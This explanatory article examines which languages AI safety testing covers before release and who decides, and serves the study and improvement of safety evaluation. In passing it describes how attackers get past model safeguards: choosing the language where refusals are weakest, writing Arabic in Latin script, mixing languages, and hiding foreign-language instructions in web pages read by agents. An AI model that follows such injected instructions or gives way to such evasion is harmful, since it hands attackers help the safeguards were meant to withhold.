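# Which languages AI safety testing must cover before release, and who decides

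## What it means to test a model in a language

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the leading ones can answer in hundreds of languages. Before a company releases a new model, its staff, and sometimes outside testers, look for dangerous abilities and check that the model's safeguards work. Most of this pre-deployment safety testing takes place in English and a few other widely written languages.

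People speak more than 7,000 languages. Researchers compare the safety of models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) Some cover more, and *BabelSafe* (2026), itself a multilingual benchmark, lists one with 28.

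Safety research also concentrates on English. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that English-only safety papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Chinese, the second most studied language, had about a tenth as much research as English. They also examined 24 top-ranked models whose developers had published a technical report. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described any multilingual safety training or red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully to find its faults before release).

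### Three kinds of test

When a provider says it has tested a model "in Hindi", it could mean any of three exercises, and a good result in one implies little about the others.

Tests of dangerous ability measure what a model can do, such as whether it could help someone make a pathogen or break into a company's network. They focus on uplift, which is how much the model adds to what that person could do without it. Refusals can hide this ability, so testers may use a "helpful-only" version of the model, without the usual training to decline harmful requests.

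A safeguard is anything that stops harmful output, and tests of safeguards measure what still gets through. Testers use plainly harmful requests and jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the report published with that model in July 2026, describes one evaluation that tests both ability and safeguards. The helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed to run an online influence campaign by itself, and the fully trained version refused to try.

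A model can also cause harm when the user means none. For *OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B Model and Safety Alignment Issues in a Low-Resource Language* (2025), Inuwa-Dutse questioned an OpenAI model by hand in Hausa, a West African language. The model repeatedly recommended a rat poison and an insecticide as healthy food. A test made up only of malicious requests would have missed this.

The three are easy to confuse in a language that the model handles badly. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, gave a small open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) harmful prompts, including requests for copyrighted song lyrics, in English and five other languages. The model reproduced lyrics on request in English but not in Yoruba, where it could not write fluent lyrics at all, so its failure could be mistaken for better behaviour. Gaikwad dropped the lyrics from the results.

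It helps to score irrelevant or incoherent replies separately from refusals that recognise what the user is after, as *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does. The benchmark covered ten frontier models and 27 local ones. Among the local models, the less often attacks succeeded against a model, the more often it tended to fail to engage with the prompt (the correlation between the two rates was −0.81). That kind of safety may well disappear when the next version of a model is better at the language.

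### The model and the product

Most people use AI models only through products, in which the provider has added standing instructions (the system prompt) and often separate filters that check inputs and outputs. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two main defences, which are including examples of refusal in the model's training and using "guard" models to check inputs and outputs after deployment.

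Safeguards and standing instructions added to a model can change test results considerably. In 2026, Anthropic released one model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, had the relevant safeguards lifted. A test of Fable 5 alone could not show what the underlying model would do without the extra safeguards. Standing instructions on Anthropic's own site, claude.ai, improved Opus 5's handling of harmful requests compared with the bare interface that software developers use. Anthropic also found an improvement on claude.ai with the later Mythos 5.1.

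A model and the filter around it may not work equally well in a given language. The model might refuse a request in Swahili while the filter works poorly in Swahili, or the reverse. Joshi and colleagues found that several open guard models had no dedicated multilingual support, and that existing ones relied on machine translation with little attention to local culture. If testers try only the finished product and it fails, they cannot tell whether to retrain the model or repair the filter. If it passes, they have learned little about a developer's app that uses the same model without the filter. With open-weight models, whoever downloads the files decides whether to use a filter.

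### From translated prompts to native testers

Language coverage means the set of languages in which testers ran a given test, and how thoroughly they ran it in each. Thoroughness matters more, because an answer that is fine in one language can be wrong in another. Suppose a user asks which flowers to bring a neighbour to thank her. In an English test, almost any bouquet is a good answer. But Choi and colleagues point out that chrysanthemums signify death in France, so a model that recommends them there as a thank-you gift has made a mistake.

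Machine translation is the least thorough way to test a model in another language. Software translates an English question, such as which flowers to give a neighbour, into French, perhaps making the neighbour a man, and the tester runs it. The tester also keeps the English marking scheme, so an answer recommending chrysanthemums passes, even though the French associate them with funerals. Harmful prompts can lose more, because translation drops slang, euphemism, religious and political references, and the mixing of languages. Gaikwad argues that any of these can carry an attack.

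The next method is translation checked by a native speaker, who restores the neighbour's sex and picks a natural form of address. But the checker only has to make the translation faithful to the English, where chrysanthemums raise no problem, so they still pass. Wang, Tu and colleagues used this method for *All Languages Matter* (2023), an early benchmark, running the text through Google Translate and then having professional translators proofread it twice. They conceded that translated sentences may not represent the harm in other cultures.

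Translated test prompts can be very accurate. When native speakers rated machine-translated prompts for *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), 41 of 50 got the top mark for fidelity. But errors do get through, and in a safety test a small one can decide the outcome. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint exercise in which government testing bodies from several countries tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using translations that native speakers had validated. In one Malay prompt, the English "forge", as in forging handwriting, had still become a neutral word for "copy", so any difference between the English and Malay answers to that prompt is partly due to the difference in wording.

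When test prompts are written natively, the author starts from local knowledge. A French author who knows that chrysanthemums are associated with funerals in France writes a question about flowers and marks down any answer that suggests them. Choi and colleagues make such problems harder to notice by placing them in a longer request about something else. In a Turkish example, the user mentions in passing a plan to throw away bread, which is disrespectful in Türkiye. Their harmful prompts are local as well. One set concerns fraud that exploits *jeonse*, the South Korean system of lump-sum housing deposits, which would not come up in a translation of a general English prompt. For a Hausa assistant, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) lists farmer–herder conflict, Boko Haram and false claims about traditional medicine among the sensitive topics.

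Tests called "native" are often only partly the work of native speakers. In XL-SafetyBench, language models draft the candidates and two native speakers per country choose among them. Native writing also makes scores harder to compare across languages. If French and Korean testers ask different questions, a lower score in Korean may only mean that the Korean questions were harder. Choi and colleagues address this by testing every country on 25 shared types of harm and 25 of its own.

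The last step, open-ended red-teaming, does not use the fixed list. A French speaker asks about the flowers, then asks what the model would bring to a funeral, and follows up on whatever looks wrong. Inuwa-Dutse's manual probing in Hausa was open-ended in this way. This method can find faults that nobody thought to include in a benchmark, but it can't reliably measure how often they occur, and a second tester may not find the same ones.

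Existing benchmarks fall at different points on this scale. The table is based on descriptions in XL-SafetyBench, BabelSafe and *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a review of 50 studies by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026).

| Benchmark | Languages | Where the prompts come from |
|---|---|---|
| Aya Red-teaming | 8 | People wrote them directly in each language |
| MultiJail | English and 9 others | Translation from English |
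| XSafety | 10 | Translation |
| XL-SafetyBench | 10 country–language pairs | Models drafted them in the local language, native speakers chose |
| LinguaSafe | 12 | A mix of translated, adapted and native prompts |
| PolyGuardPrompts | 17 | Real conversations, plus machine translations that people checked |

A count of languages doesn't show how thoroughly each one was tested, even within a single exercise. Cantonese and Farsi are both on the joint exercise's list of ten languages, but the Cantonese part used 148 of the full set of 699 prompts and the Farsi part used 248. Neither part included the jailbreak prompts.

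Covering a language also includes grading the model's answers in it. Many testers use a model judge, a language model that grades answers in place of a human. In Farsi, where a blunt refusal can sound rude, the tested models often explained first and declined later, and the judge missed refusals that did not come at the start of the answer. Averaging scores across languages can also hide poor results in one of them. Yong and colleagues recalculated the 2023 scores of an older model, Vicuna, and found an average harmlessness of 69 out of 100 across ten languages, but a score of 18 in Bengali.

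### What counts as one language

If a list of required languages just says "Cantonese", testers still have to choose a dialect, a way of writing it, and the laws and customs to judge answers by. Cantonese has more than 85 million native speakers, around a dozen spoken dialects and no standard spelling. The Canadian team that prepared the Cantonese test for the joint exercise chose the Hong Kong dialect, written in traditional Chinese characters. They judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. This made some prompts invalid. For example, the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* had already expired in Canada.

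One of the models answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42% entirely in Mandarin, so it is unclear which language the test covered.

Other languages raise the same problem in other forms. The Farsi prompts were in formal Farsi, but people may well chat with a model in informal Farsi, which differs substantially. Malay is written in Latin script for most purposes, but an older Arabic-derived script survives in religious and cultural use. Script alone can affect safety. Yong and colleagues cite work by Al Ghanim and colleagues in which models refused harmful requests in standard Arabic script but complied when the Arabic was written in Latin letters, as many Arabic speakers type it.

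Many people also mix languages within a sentence. Telugu speakers in southern India, for example, often mix English or Hindi words into their Telugu online. Researchers tend to study mixing as a jailbreak technique, but Lemofouet and colleagues note that in Africa it is a common way of talking. A test written only in Yoruba or only in Telugu may therefore represent fewer speakers than the testers assume.

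A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few tools or trained annotators, however many people speak it. Hausa, for example, has about 100 million speakers. Telugu is the 18th most spoken language in the world, but Vij and colleagues found no large model whose provider explicitly listed it as supported. They also compare Farsi with French. Farsi has more than 60 million native speakers and French around 80 million, yet Farsi is low-resource, while French makes up 4.3% of the pages in a recent edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers use for training.

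### Who could choose

Four parties could decide which languages a test covers. Providers have the model first and can test it while there is still time to change it. Regulators, such as the European Commission's AI Office, can enforce providers' legal duties. National evaluation institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI, can draw on native speakers in their own countries. Speakers of a language know which answers cause harm where they live, and Lemofouet and colleagues want African language communities to help define the safety standards.

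Later sections compare these parties by four powers: choosing the list of languages, paying for the work, running the tests, and stopping a release. Different parties can hold these powers. Whoever pays can shorten someone else's list, and whoever runs the tests needs access to a model that is not yet public. A tester who finds a problem but has no power to stop the release can only advise against it. The institutes in the joint exercise picked languages in which they had fluent staff, prepared the prompts, ran the tests and marked the answers. But they could not have stopped the release of either model, because Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 were already public.

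## Test the languages the company says it supports

The simplest rule is for the company to list the languages its model is meant to work in and test the model in those languages before release.

In 2025, independent experts were drafting the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary code that providers of general-purpose models can use to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. An unnamed company or industry group asked the drafters to limit multilingual tests for systemic risks (large-scale risks specific to the most capable models) to the languages that a provider claims to support. Its submission, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, which is in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to a measure that it took to cover all major European languages.

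### The case for the provider's list

In one paragraph, the submission argues that data on particular languages and cultures are scarce throughout the industry, and that even providers that want to support languages other than English lack the tools to measure and reduce systemic risks in them at scale. It concludes that companies should concentrate on the languages they claim to support, and that the industry should coordinate the development of multilingual tests. It gives no cost figures and does not specify which languages lack tests. It also cites limited resources in opposing several unrelated duties, including compulsory outside testing and near-miss reporting, so the argument about languages is part of a general plea for a shorter code.

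Another argument for the rule is that a test result is most useful to a company that can act on it. To fix a fault in Korean, a company needs Korean examples to train on, Korean speakers to check the new answers, and a filter that works in Korean. A company that sells its model in South Korea probably has all of these. It may have none of them for Hausa, in which case a bad result in Hausa would force it to either hold the model back from everyone or release it with a known fault.

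A long list can also produce bad tests. If compliance depends on the number of languages tested, the cheapest way to comply is to machine-translate English prompts and have a model grade the answers. Even the joint exercise by government testing bodies, which was done more carefully, had errors in its translations and grading. A company that tests eight languages with native speakers may learn more than one that tests fifty by machine, and is less likely to give people false confidence about the other forty-two.

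Drug approval works similarly. A drug maker seeks approval for particular conditions and runs its trials on those, although doctors may prescribe the drug for others. A doctor who does so knows that the use is unapproved and monitors the patient, but nobody does this for a person who writes to a chatbot in a language the company hasn't said it supports.

The proposal for shared tests is the most useful part of the submission. Every company that supports Korean needs much the same Korean test, so hiring separate translators and graders is wasteful. Yong and colleagues describe one way to make safety data for a new language more cheaply. A model drafts harmful and harmless texts, then criticises and revises them against human-written principles that describe harms specific to a culture. They propose this for training data, but a shared test could start in the same way. Linguists and anthropologists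 would still need to help write the principles, and native speakers would need to check the results. The method also requires a model that is already good at the language, so it would help least with languages that have the least data.

Industry-wide coordination would not necessarily reach the languages that most need it either. Companies have a reason to pool money for a test that each would otherwise have to buy. If no company says it supports Telugu, none has to buy a Telugu test, so they have no cost to share.

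### What counts as support

The rule depends on the meaning of "support", which the submission does not define. Supporting a language could mean that the company has translated its app's menus, trained the model on examples in that language, or published test scores for it. It could also mean only that the model will reply.

A company can call its model multilingual without saying which languages it supports. The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes Claude as multilingual and says that it typically replies in the user's language and that "Output quality varies by language," but the passage doesn't list the languages. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between that section of the new card and earlier versions, so the wording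 has probably carried over.

If replying in a language counts as supporting it, Anthropic supports every language that Claude can write, and the rule would require far more testing than any company does now. If support requires an explicit list, the passage doesn't commit Anthropic to anything. A rule based on the provider's claims would first have to define what counts as support, since companies would otherwise have good reason to write vaguely.

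California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. With each new frontier model, a developer must publish a report that lists the languages the model supports, but the law does not require the developer to test safety in those languages. Anthropic says its compliance framework is meant to satisfy this law, among others, and its short statement that Claude is multilingual may be its response to the language requirement.

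A firmer definition would count a language as supported if the company publishes scores for it. Anthropic reports Claude's results on GMMLU, a set of exam questions available in 42 languages, and on MILU, a similar test for the languages of India. A company that publishes a score to show how good its model is in a language can hardly deny supporting that language. Under this definition, Anthropic would have to run safety tests in several Indian languages, but Hindi is the only one included in its main test of harmful requests.

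### What companies report testing

Besides a system card for each model, the leading companies publish a frontier safety framework, which contains their standing rules for severe risks.

Frameworks are based on thresholds of ability. One threshold in Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, is CB-1, which concerns chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches it if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 reaches it. The Thresholds's definition doesn't depend on the language the person asks in, and a short list of languages does little damage for this kind of test. If a model can give the help in English, the company already knows that the ability exists, and someone with poor English can have the answer translated.

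Language matters most for manipulation, because a campaign to sway voters has to be in their own language and sound local. Anthropic ran a simulated influence campaign with a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. The model scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of concern about manipulation, but the company called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. In its submission, industry asked the drafters to remove manipulation from the Code's list of risks that providers must assess, arguing that it depends too much on how others deploy a model. If the drafters had granted both requests, providers could have left out manipulation as well as many languages.

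Tests of safeguards depend on language much more directly. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 single harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, covering 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, and measured how often the reply gave no help with the harm. It then sent harmless requests on the same subjects in the same languages to see whether the model refused too much. The table gives these results alongside those for child safety and self-harm, first without a system prompt and then with the one used on claude.ai.

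| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Languages | Without system prompt | On claude.ai | Results by language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests | Seven, named | 94.67% harmless | 99.53% harmless | Not given |
| Single benign requests | Same seven | 0% refused | 0.34% refused | Not given |
| Child safety, single harmful requests | "All tested languages" | 99.90% harmless | 99.98% harmless | Not given |
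| Suicide and self-harm, single risky requests | "All tested languages" | 99.30% harmless | 100% harmless | Not given |
| Child safety, long conversations | None named | 84% appropriate | 100% appropriate | Not given |
| Suicide and self-harm, long conversations | None named | 60% appropriate | 94% appropriate | Not given |

Seven languages is more than many companies have reported, and they span six scripts. But they leave out Spanish, Portuguese and Bengali, which are among the most widely spoken languages in the world. French and English are the only official EU languages of the seven.

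Because Anthropic pools the seven languages, readers can't tell from the scores how the model does in any one of them. If each language had the same number of prompts, a rate of 94.67% could mean that the model did equally well in all seven, or that it was perfect in six and gave harmless replies to only about 63% of the prompts in the seventh. Under the same assumption, the 99.53% rate on claude.ai means that the rate in the worst language was at least about 97%. The model also had a perfect score there on single requests about self-harm, so it must have handled those requests perfectly in every language tested.

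Anthropic breaks its results down by subject. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 did slightly worse than the earlier Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic traced most of the gap to questions about illegal drugs, where the model refused the main request but then gave related practical detail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from three weeks later, again attributes a small drop mainly to requests about illegal substances. A company that can sort results by subject could presumably also sort them by language with almost no extra effort.

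The weakest results in the table come from the long conversations. For these, Anthropic's experts write a description of a user's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that user over many turns. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately from start to finish in only 60% of the conversations about suicide and self-harm. The card also names no language for these tests, even though one set of scenarios includes adapting a state's propaganda for new audiences, which usually involves more than one language.

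When a safety document names no language, the testers most likely used English. Yong and colleagues found that 50.6% of the English-only safety papers they reviewed didn't name the language they studied, while every paper on other languages did. Company reports may not follow the same pattern, but readers have little other evidence.

Anthropic also ran the tests above without the live monitoring that it adds in production, so the results do not show whether its filters work as well in Korean as in English. For cyberattacks, where Fable 5.1 relies heavily on such filters, the firm 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts against the protected model and got nothing that an attacker could use as a weapon. Anthropic's summary of that work does not list the languages of the prompts.

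OpenAI organises its reports by subject too. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the parts on model safety and robustness have headings for images, users under 18, agents, jailbreaks and prompt injection (hidden instructions in material that the model reads). They have no heading for languages, although results by language could appear under another heading. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, sorts dangerous abilities into biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

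Older evidence suggests that many companies did not meet even the standard the submission proposed. Yong and colleagues surveyed 24 models from near the top of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users vote for the better of two answers, so these were among the most popular models of early 2025. Twenty of the models were multilingual, but only five of the 24 came with a report of multilingual safety work. At least 15 multilingual models therefore had no published account of such work in the languages they were built to serve. Their providers may have done the work without reporting it, but a rule based on supported languages would at least have required them to show it.

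### How the choice of languages changes a score

A provider that picks the test languages also influences its own average score. Scores for older models, which Yong and colleagues reprint from *All Languages Matter*, illustrate this. Vicuna averaged 69.3 out of 100 across all ten languages, including Bengali and Arabic, where it had two of its three lowest scores. Llama 2 averaged 77.5 across only eight languages, because it had no scores in Bengali or Arabic.

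If Vicuna's average leaves out Arabic and Bengali as well, it rises to 78.9 and passes Llama 2. Vicuna gains almost ten points without any change to the model. Nobody did this on purpose, but any company could deliberately raise its score this way if the rule relied on the provider's own list of languages.

Yong and colleagues recommend that developers publish a model's score in its worst language alongside its average across languages. The two scores can rank models differently. ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM 2 (85.6 against 82.2) but a lower worst score (62.6 against 70.1). ChatGPT's worst score was in Bengali, so someone who speaks only Bengali would want to know it.

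They also argue, in favour of the provider's list, that averages are unsuitable for comparing models that support different languages, because a model's score can fall because of a language it was never meant to support. This is a reason to report unsupported languages separately, but it doesn't justify leaving them untested.

### Languages that nobody declared

The main difficulty with this rule is that companies decide which languages to advertise but have much less control over which languages a model learns. A company can therefore reduce its required testing by listing fewer languages, even though the model's abilities stay the same.

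Developers train models on enormous amounts of web text, some of it in languages they never set out to include. Even a collection meant to be English contains stray pages in other languages. Models also apply what they learn in one language to others, so a modest amount of text in a language can be enough for a model to answer usefully in it. Developers train the model to refuse in a separate, later step that uses far fewer examples, most of them in English or Chinese. Yong and colleagues report that this refusal training carries over between languages less well than training against toxic or biased text does.

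They also found that developers mostly red-team the languages used in this later training, so the tests tend to cover the languages where the safeguards are likely to be strongest. Because of the stray text, they question whether exempting the other languages is justified.

Their example is Llama 3, for which Meta reported red-teaming results in eight languages, six of them high-resource. Other developers then adapted the model for languages outside those tests, including Indonesian, because it was good at many languages and anyone could download it. In the joint exercise by government testing bodies, one of the two models officially covered only English, but the testers could still question it in ten languages.

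The rule also gives companies an incentive to drop a language from the list instead of fixing the model. A provider might discover shortly before release that its model gives dangerous medical advice in Hausa. It could retrain the model, which takes time and needs Hausa speakers, but removing Hausa from the list of supported languages would be much faster. Hausa speakers would then still get the same dangerous advice.

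Defenders of the rule can answer that companies want customers, so they have a reason to advertise the languages in which their models are useful, and must then test those languages. This is plausible for Korean or German, but much less so for languages whose speakers have little money to spend on software. Even a language as widely spoken as Telugu can go unlisted.

They can also say that whoever claims to support a language should test it. If another developer adapts Llama 3 for Indonesian and offers it to Indonesians, that developer has declared the language and should do the testing. This seems partly fair, but the second developer is usually smaller and did not design the model's safety training. Yong and colleagues list it as an open question how much of that training survives when someone adapts a model to a new language. The argument also doesn't cover people who write to the original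 model in Indonesian.

The submission's answer is that the tools do not exist, and for many languages this is true. If the law required companies to run tests that nobody has written, they would produce paperwork or machine-translated prompts. But the shortage exists partly because few people will build a test that no company has to run. The argument is also weakest for the languages the submission was about. French and German have plenty of text, translators and trained annotators, and most major European languages are far better supplied than Hausa or Telugu. The shortage justifies a timetable that starts with the languages for which tests are ready, but it does not justify a permanent exemption for every language off the list.

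### Ways to repair the rule

Yong and colleagues suggest that developers publish a disclaimer for each language in which they have done no safety work. Speakers could then decide whether to use the model, and the gap would publicly embarrass the company. Disclaimers would cost little and could easily be added to a list of supported languages. But they would have to appear in the product and in the user's own language, because few Hausa speakers will read an English system card of more than 200 pages. Even then, a disclaimer would protect only the people who read it, not the victims of someone who uses an untested language to get harmful instructions.

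A company could instead have the model decline to answer in any language that is not on its list. This would remove the duty to test those languages and most of the risk from leaving them untested. It would also take a useful tool away from people who have few others, many of whom would probably prefer an imperfect assistant to none. The block would also be unreliable, because software would have to recognise the language of every message, including Arabic typed in Latin letters and sentences that mix Telugu with English. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model could remove the block.

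The most promising fix is to base the testing requirement on the model's measured ability in each language. The provider would first run an inexpensive test of general ability in many languages, as Anthropic already does with GMMLU. It would then have to test safeguards in every language where the model scored above a set level, including languages it didn't advertise. A provider therefore couldn't avoid the requirement by deleting a language from its web page.

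This would catch undeclared languages in which a model is fluent, the worst gap in the rule, but it would miss harm caused by poor fluency. The OpenAI model recommended rat poison as food in Hausa probably because it handled Hausa badly, and a model like that might well score below the level that triggers a test. Somebody would also have to set that level, and if the provider set it, the provider would again control the list.

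### Who holds the four powers

Under this rule, the provider chooses the languages. Providers already do this. Anthropic picked the seven languages for Fable 5.1, and the card's account of the test does not explain why. The provider also pays for the testing, though several companies might share the cost of a common test.

The provider also runs most of the tests. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself. It also gave outside evaluators versions of the model with and without harmlessness training, and it hires crowd workers through other firms for safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Either group could include native speakers of languages that Anthropic's staff do not speak.

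Under the industry submission, outside testing would have stayed optional, and the drafters would have encouraged it before release only if a model posed additional risks compared with existing ones, the provider lacked the expertise to assess them, and qualified assessors were available. The provider would presumably judge whether it lacked expertise, which is especially hard for languages because a team without a Hausa speaker can't tell which Hausa answers it has misread. The submission would, however, have made it easier to use native speakers in companies' own testing teams, because it opposed requiring formal qualifications such as a doctorate. Few people who are fluent in a low-resource language also have a doctorate in a relevant field, so the requirement could have excluded most of them.

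The provider also decides whether to stop a release. Anthropic says outside evaluators' findings contribute to its launch decisions. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 had a lower rate of harmless replies to single requests than any of the four earlier Claude models in the same comparison. Anthropic published that result, explained that the system prompt on claude.ai largely made up for it, and released the model.

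## Test the languages attackers might use, in order of risk

An attacker can write to a model in any language it handles, even if the provider does not list that language as supported. Some people therefore argue that testers should start by asking who might misuse the model and in which languages its safeguards are most likely to fail.

The Frontier Model Forum takes this view in its July 2026 brief on multilingual testing. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have seats on the Forum's board, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). The brief covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks.

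### What the Forum proposes

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers choose languages by risk and weigh five things:

- how many people speak the language
- its language family and script
- whether it is low-resource
- how active attackers are in the region
- how likely attackers are to exploit weaker safeguards in it

Because nobody can test 7,000 languages in depth, the Forum suggests three tiers. High-priority languages would get the full set of evaluations and additional languages a basic set. Low-resource languages would get a "minimum safety floor" and some research funding.

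The Forum wants jailbreaks and other adversarial tests to cover a wider range of languages, because an attack can work in a language that few people normally use with the model. Attackers can also mix languages in one prompt, switch scripts, or hide instructions in foreign-language text on a web page that an AI agent will read. The agent's user may never see that text.

The Forum wants tests in these fields to measure uplift as well as refusals. Testers therefore need a baseline of what the same person could do without the model, given their skills, tools and time. The Forum proposes building baselines from web searches in each language. If little virology is available in Swahili, a correct answer in Swahili gives more uplift to someone who reads only Swahili. But an attacker with translation software can also search the English web, so a Swahili-only baseline would overstate their uplift.

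Risk also depends on local conditions. An answer that seems low-risk in most places may give real help to an attacker in a country with no controls on access to biological materials. The Forum adds that English-only tests may understate a model's dangerous abilities because some technical knowledge is available mainly in other languages.

### Why the weakest language matters most

The argument for ranking languages by threat depends on how risk adds up across languages, which is different for attackers and for ordinary users.

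Take one language, and let *b* be the share of jailbreak attempts that get past the safeguards. Let *u* be the share of the resulting answers that are accurate and clear enough to use. An attempt in that language then gives the attacker something usable with probability *b* × *u*. An attacker who can choose any language will choose the one where this is highest:

misuse risk = the largest value of *b* × *u* in any language

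The number of speakers does not appear in this formula, and good safeguards in other languages do not lower the result.

Ordinary users mostly write in their own language. If *n* people use the model in a language and it harms a share *f* of them in a year, then:

harm to users = the sum of *n* × *f* over all languages

The table shows an invented example with three languages. None of the numbers come from a real model.

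| Invented language | Users (*n*) | Share harmed per year (*f*) | People harmed | Jailbreaks that succeed (*b*) | Answers that are usable (*u*) | *b* × *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 million | 0.5% | 1,000,000 | 2% | 95% | 1.9% |
| B | 20 million | 2% | 400,000 | 20% | 90% | 18% |
| C | 1 million | 10% | 100,000 | 60% | 5% | 3% |

Ranked by harm to users, the order is A, B, C. Ranked by misuse risk, it is B, C, A.

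Suppose the provider can improve only one language. Halving the rate of harm in A would spare 500,000 people, as many as removing all the harm in B and C together. But attackers would keep using B, so misuse risk would stay at 18%. If the provider instead cut the jailbreak success rate in B from 20% to 2%, misuse risk would fall to 3%. It would not fall further, because attackers would switch to C.

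Safeguards fail most often in language C, but the model writes it so badly that only one answer in twenty is usable. If half of the next version's answers in C were usable, the figure for C would rise to 30%, making it the riskiest language even if the safeguards hadn't changed. Developers would therefore have to redo the ranking for each new model.

If testers leave out a language with a million users, they can miss harm to at most a million users, but they could also miss a misuse risk greater than in any language they tested. A test of ten languages therefore shows only that misuse risk is at least as high as in the worst of the ten. This is a good reason to run adversarial tests in more languages. It also suggests checking many languages quickly and then studying the worst few closely.

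Attackers don't always find the weakest language, because they may not know which it is and each attempt could alert the provider. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible at present, so it also monitors use and keeps customer data from Fable 5 for 30 days. These measures make it riskier to search for a weak language, provided the monitoring works in the languages the attacker tries. Less determined attackers may write in their own language, so for them the level of threat in each region matters. The weakest language is a better guide to the risk from determined attackers, especially since one person who finds a weak language can tell others.

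Attackers can choose the model as well as the language, so repairing one model's safeguards in Hausa achieves little if a rival model gives the same help in English. Anthropic similarly argued, about a reported jailbreak of Fable 5, that other public models could find the same minor software flaws without a jailbreak. Searching many languages for weak safeguards is therefore most valuable for models with dangerous capabilities that no other available model has.

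### Who may see the prompts

Testing for these risks takes both native fluency and expertise in weapons or cybersecurity. To cover ten languages and five fields (chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber), a company would need testers for fifty combinations. Few people can both judge a virology protocol and write natural Telugu. The company could pair a scientist with a native speaker, but then more people would see dangerous material.

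The Frontier Model Forum warns that export controls may also restrict who can see the prompts. The US regulation *Licenses for the Export of Technical Data and Classified Defense Articles* (eCFR) requires Americans to get a licence before disclosing arms-related technical data to a foreign person, whether in conversation, on paper or by email, unless an exemption applies.

The Export Administration Regulations, a separate set of rules, can apply even when nothing leaves the country. According to *What is a deemed export?*, a guide from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

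A company in California might want a Korean chemist to write prompts that contain controlled technical details. Under the Commerce Department's rules, it could show those details to a chemist who is a US citizen or permanent resident without a licence, but it might need a licence to show them to a chemist on a work visa. The rule favours people who have settled in the United States, who may know less about what a South Korean laboratory can buy today. Both sets of rules exempt public information, so prompts drawn entirely from published papers should cause less trouble.

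Governments can also restrict access to the model. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic believed the reason was a reported jailbreak, and it disabled both models for all customers to comply. While the order was in force, a Nigerian citizen on Anthropic's staff could not have tested either model in Hausa. The government lifted the restrictions about three weeks later (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Its letter, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, also ended the licence requirement for deemed exports of the models.

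Secrecy is a particular problem for nuclear risks. When Anthropic developed a nuclear content filter with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency had to keep some information classified, so Anthropic used sample prompts from the agency to generate hundreds of artificial test cases. Testers could use the same method to give translators unclassified prompts, though these might miss whatever made the classified ones important.

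Every translator, online translation service and annotation platform is another place where prompts could leak. Testers would need to run any machine translation software on secure machines. Leaks also spoil tests. The Frontier Model Forum points out that most multilingual benchmarks are translations of older English ones, so a model that saw the English version in training has an advantage on the translation too. It recommends keeping test sets private and replacing them regularly.

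These limits affect tests of dangerous ability more than tests of safeguards. To test whether a model refuses when asked in Telugu for help with a weapon, testers need a plainly dangerous request, but it needn't contain secrets. An expert still has to judge whether the answer would work, but can often do so from an English translation. An attacker who chose Telugu only for its weak safeguards would probably translate the answer too, so it is fair to grade the translation.

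### Missing weights and an undefined floor

The Frontier Model Forum doesn't say how to weigh its criteria, and they can conflict. It lists low-resource status among the grounds for covering a language, but it also lists the availability of resources among the grounds for the top tier. Hausa, for example, could go in the top tier because it has many speakers or in the bottom tier because it is low-resource. Two companies could apply the criteria honestly and end up with very different lists.

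Resource level is also an imperfect guide to risk, as *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, found with Swahili as an outlier.

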